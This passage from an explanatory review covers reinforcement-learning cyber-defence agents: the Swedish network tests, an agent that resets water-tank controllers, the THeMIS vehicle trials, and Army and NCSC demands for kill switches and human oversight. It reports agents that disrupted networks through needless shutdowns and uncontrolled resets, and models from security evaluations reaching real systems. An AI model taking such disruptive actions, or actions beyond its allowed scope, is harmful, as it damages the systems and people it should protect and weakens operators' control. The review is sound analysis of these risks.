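| Agent trained with faulty alerts | 1,655 + 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 | 8,597 |
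| Human operators | 2,141 + 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 | 2,875 |

The agent trained with perfect alerts limited Lore's damage more than any other automated defender, but it did so by disabling much of the network. Against the guided attacker, its defence disrupted the network as much as shutting down almost ten office computers for the full two hours, while the human operators' defence disrupted it less than shutting down one.

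Only the agent trained with faulty alerts defended the network more efficiently than the rule, though the paper's summary describes both reinforcement-learning agents as more efficient. The other agent had a higher total cost than the rule against both attackers, with or without simulated staff.

The two trained agents differed only in the alerts they received during training. For the better one, the simulator gave each possible sign of an attack a 1 percent chance of appearing falsely and a 1 percent chance of going missing. This made the agent more cautious, and it waited in 94 percent of its decisions, compared with 85 percent for the other agent. On the virtual machines with staff present, the measured rate of false alerts was 3.3 percent per step, or about eight appearances of a given false sign in two hours. Training with a rate closer to this one might improve the agent further.

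Even the better agent was worth using only against the exploratory attacker, where it lowered the total cost by about a fifth compared with doing nothing, though its results varied widely from run to run. It doubled the total cost against the guided attacker. The people did far better than doing nothing against the exploratory attacker and about the same as doing nothing against the guided one. But only five people took part, all with experience in reading security logs, so their averages are rough.

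The agents also had help from the team, who translated Wazuh's alerts into signs of attack by hand, using a week of data from Lore and the simulated staff on the same network. Another organisation would have to repeat that work for its own alerts.

#### What went wrong during the tests

The paper's appendix describes several mishaps that a simulator would probably have hidden. In the most misleading one, a fault left Lore almost inactive for several rounds, and the team at first credited the defenders with stopping Lore. They discovered the fault only when a defender that did nothing performed very well. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to check that Lore was working.

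Some of the agent's commands had side effects. The first version of the traffic block also stopped the machine from sending alerts, so the agent couldn't detect anything that happened there. The team had also planned an action for removing user accounts, but they dropped it because Lore usually took over the root account, and removing that account broke the machine.

Wazuh sometimes failed to carry out other commands because its queues were full, but the agent's records showed those commands as successful. In an early version, the simulated staff turned their machines back on after the agent had shut them down. The team removed that ability, although real staff would have it.

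The machine where Lore started also had no monitoring software throughout the evaluation, because of a mistake that nobody noticed in time. The agents couldn't see what happened on that machine or act on it, so Lore could keep scanning the network even when it couldn't get into anything else.

### The industrial agent that resets machines

*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes Le and Stadler's agent for defending two water tanks, which reads packet counts and decides whether to restart the running industrial process. The experiment emulated the plant in containers, which are isolated compartments on one computer, so no real plant was at risk.

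The emulation is still fairly realistic. The tank controllers run OpenPLC, a working control program, and exchange messages in a common industrial protocol. The attacker guesses passwords, exploits a known flaw in file-sharing software and uploads altered programs to the controllers. Meanwhile, simulated office staff and an engineer produce ordinary traffic.

The agent receives six packet counts every 30 seconds. One covers traffic between the parts of the network, three cover traffic between the office network and each supervisory computer, and two cover traffic to and from each tank's controller. A reset restarts the target and changes its address and login details. The system then sends the new address to the machines that need it.

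#### What the 14 days of traffic were for

Le and Stadler ran the emulated plant for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days, and recorded the packet counts. They built a simulator from these records and trained the agent in it. Each training run consisted of 5 million simulated steps and took about an hour on a laptop processor. At 30 seconds per step, the same training on the emulated plant would have taken almost five years.

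Fourteen days was far too short to measure everything the simulator needed. The model has 7,500 states and 7 possible defensive actions, which makes 52,500 combinations. Le and Stadler estimate that each combination would need about 2,000 measurements, so the full set would take roughly a century to collect.

They therefore assumed that the packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment, which leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions. For example, a reset interrupts a machine's normal traffic on the emulated plant but doesn't change the packet counts in the simulator. An agent trained in the simulator can't learn to recognise the disturbances it causes.

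#### How well the training transferred

Le and Stadler tested each trained defender on the emulated plant in 20 attacks by each of three scripted attackers. Each attack lasted 50 minutes. The best agent performed almost as well as a defender with full information, but it scored worse than it had in the simulator, which Le and Stadler attribute to the simplifications in their model.

The results appear as charts rather than exact figures, and they show only total costs. An operator would want to know how many resets were unnecessary and how long the tanks were out of control. The emulation test also left out the simple threshold rule that the agent had beaten in simulation, so it doesn't show whether the agent keeps that advantage when real software produces the traffic.

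Pogorelec points out another limit. The agent did well against attackers whose behaviour was already built into the model it uses to estimate how far an intruder has got. One of the three attackers avoids recently reset machines, but it is still a script that the agent faced in training.

The only safeguard against needless resets is the penalty for resetting in the agent's reward. The agent has no equivalent of BALLAST's safety shield, so nothing prevents it from resetting a tank's controller at a dangerous moment. Le and Stadler plan to add safety constraints and test the method on an industrial test bed with a partner company.

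### Tests on physical equipment

The clearest published test on physical equipment used a vehicle instead of an office network. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained agents to protect the THeMIS, an unmanned ground vehicle that Ukraine has received for evacuating casualties and clearing routes. The vehicle's sensors, controls and motors exchange messages over an internal network.

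The attack was a simple program that switched a randomly chosen component on or off, which could stop the vehicle. In the easier version, the components were the brake, the generator and the high-voltage system. The agent could turn a component on or off, or do nothing. Madsen and colleagues assumed that another system had already detected the attack, so the agent only had to choose a response.

In training, the agent gained 1 point for each step in which the vehicle was driving and another if it left the vehicle alone. It lost 10 points for interfering with a moving vehicle, which strongly discouraged unnecessary action. It gained 50 points when the vehicle reached its destination.

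The agents trained in a simple simulator, where the vehicle had to reach position 800 within 1,800 steps. In the easier version, the two types of agent averaged 1,587 and 1,610 steps. With three more components to protect, they averaged 1,742 and 1,760, so many runs must have come close to the time limit or reached it. The agents then ran in a more detailed simulator and finally on the vehicle itself.

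The tests on the vehicle took two days, and the first was mainly spent debugging. On the second day, the agent's commands reached the right components and the vehicle started moving again after attacks. But the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking, and its tracks responded with a delay that the simulator hadn't included. Attacks and responses followed each other so quickly that the vehicle behaved differently from its simulated version.

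Madsen and colleagues call the test successful because it demonstrated their method on a real vehicle. It shows that a policy trained in a simple program can control real hardware, but they didn't measure how often the vehicle completed its mission, so we can't tell from the test how well the policy defends it.

#### The British and American programmes

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme tried to cover everything from simulation to hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, it developed Yawning Titan and three more realistic environments: PrimAITE, a simulator; Imaginary Yak, a closed-source emulator; and PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE and move it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 account of the work that reports some success, but only after a major engineering effort.

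The programme's researchers also tested a "first aid" agent on a physical test bed with servers, laptops, sensors and a small robot. They judged that its responses to a real attack were comparable to a human defender's.

The American counterpart is CASTLE, a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* describes a plan to build realistic networks for training defensive agents and to publish the resulting data so that others can compare their methods. CASTLE helped to fund Le and Stadler's work and supported an emulated test bed at Vanderbilt University, where researchers evaluated agents that combine learning with explicit rules. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report on the Vanderbilt project, describes its agent as robust to adaptive attackers.

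According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, British, American and Canadian defence bodies formalised a joint effort in 2024. The paper describes the goal of this research as fully autonomous defence, with faster responses and less need for human intervention.

### Why a realistic network isn't enough

In April 2026, Hicks and colleagues divided the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the real and simulated networks, including their machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers turn the network into a learning task with observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Training on a working network would remove the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap.

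A single restore shows the difference. Suppose an agent resets a file server that 30 people use, and the reset takes ten minutes.

| Part of the problem | Virtualisation gap | Modelling gap |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | The simulated server comes back immediately | The agent's task counts ten minutes as one ordinary step |
| Missing alerts | The simulated monitoring never fails or goes offline | The observation doesn't distinguish a silent machine from a clean one |
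| Interrupted users | The simulator has no users | The reward deducts the same amount however many people are working |

With 30-second steps, the 10-minute restore takes 20 steps. If the agent can't do anything else in that time, the attacker can make 20 moves on other machines without a response. A real security team could work on several machines at once, so making the agent wait can also be unrealistic. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulators in which actions take different lengths of time and can overlap. One they name, R3ACE, treats time as continuous, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

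The server may also send no alerts during the restore. An agent that has learned to treat a lack of alerts as a good sign could count the restore as successful even if it failed or never started. The Swedish team had a similar problem when its traffic block cut off a machine's alerts.

Simulators can have the opposite flaw and give an agent information that no monitoring tool could provide, such as whether a host is really compromised. Participants in Hicks and colleagues' workshop called these "magic" observations. Cyberwheel avoids them by building its observations from existing detection tools.

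Together, the 30 users lose up to five hours of work. CAGE 4's simulated users and longer restores narrow both gaps. In the Swedish test, the users were present and the software was real, but the penalty for shutting down a computer was the same at midday as at midnight, which more realistic machines wouldn't have corrected.

Hicks and colleagues also question the usual fixed-length episodes. Some intruders stay in a network for months or years before they attack, and no real network returns to a clean state every 100 steps. An agent trained in short episodes can't learn about consequences that come after an episode ends.

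The framework helps designers find likely causes of failure, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters. To measure that, researchers would have to change one part at a time and retest the same agent. The Swedish team did this when it ran the same agents with and without simulated users.

### What operators want before they hand over control

*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) states that autonomous cyber agents "are still not used in practice". Two years later, the Swedish team wrote that its approach was far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it was sensitive to false alerts.

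The known failures of trained defenders, such as the useless restores in CAGE 4, the needless shutdowns on the Swedish network and the jerky driving of the THeMIS, come from experiments. The lack of known operational failures isn't evidence that these agents are safe, because they have had so little operational use.

The best-known AI security incidents of 2026 involved general-purpose AI models, not reinforcement-learning agents trained to defend a network. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, recalls that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer.

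#### The US Army's requirements

In August 2026, the US Army asked companies for AI agents that can respond to attacks too fast for human analysts to handle. The pilot programme is called Project Griffin, or the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) reports that the agents would analyse data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive actions themselves, such as changing firewall rules and patching software.

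The Army wants the agents to have a master kill switch, a way to undo their actions and an automatic audit trail. They must tell real threats from false alarms and work under a zero-trust model, in which the network keeps checking every user and program instead of trusting those already inside. They must also avoid creating new openings for attackers.

These requirements address problems that have already appeared in experiments. An undo function would have helped the Swedish agents, which couldn't restart a machine after a false alert. An audit trail would need to record whether the agent sent each command and whether the command worked. An operator can undo a firewall rule in seconds by deleting it, but can't recover unsaved work from a computer the agent has wiped.

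Project Griffin probably concerns language models, because the Army wants to keep down "token costs" and suppliers usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text. An agent like Le and Stadler's reads six numbers and uses no tokens. The Army was still asking for proposals in August, so the project provides no evidence yet that such a system works.

#### The British advice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more cautious. In September 2026 its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, published *One does not simply defend agentically*, which argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin's article gives two reasons. Defenders often lack the clear sign of success that an attacker gets when an exploit works. A bad defensive action can also take down the systems it was meant to protect, whereas a failed attack may do nothing.

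The first reason is that, on a working network, nobody knows for certain which machines the attacker controls, so an agent would have no reliable reward to keep learning from.

Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. That conflicts, at least for now, with the joint research programme's goal of full autonomy. He says agentic defence isn't ready for organisations to rely on and advises them to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. The NCSC is itself building a system called Cyber Shield. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a national programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response".

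"Agentic" usually describes systems built around language models, and summarising reports is a typical task for such systems. Neither the advice as Martin reports it nor the NCSC's short description of Cyber Shield specifies reinforcement learning. The advice still applies to a learned policy, because a wrongly closed gateway disrupts a business whatever kind of program closes it.

Pogorelec suggests a low-risk use for part of Le and Stadler's system. The system could show an operator its running estimate of how far an intruder has got on each machine and let the operator decide whether to reset anything, which would require no reinforcement learning.

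For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A decoy meets most of these criteria well because it affects few people and is easy to remove. Resetting a tank's controller affects only one process, but that process may be critical, and the interruption can't be undone.

Many trained agents are not fully predictable, because they choose their actions partly at random. An operator could make the agent always take its most probable action, as the Swedish team did, but the same change badly weakened KEEP in CAGE 4. An organisation that wants a predictable defender would therefore need to test the agent with this change before using it.
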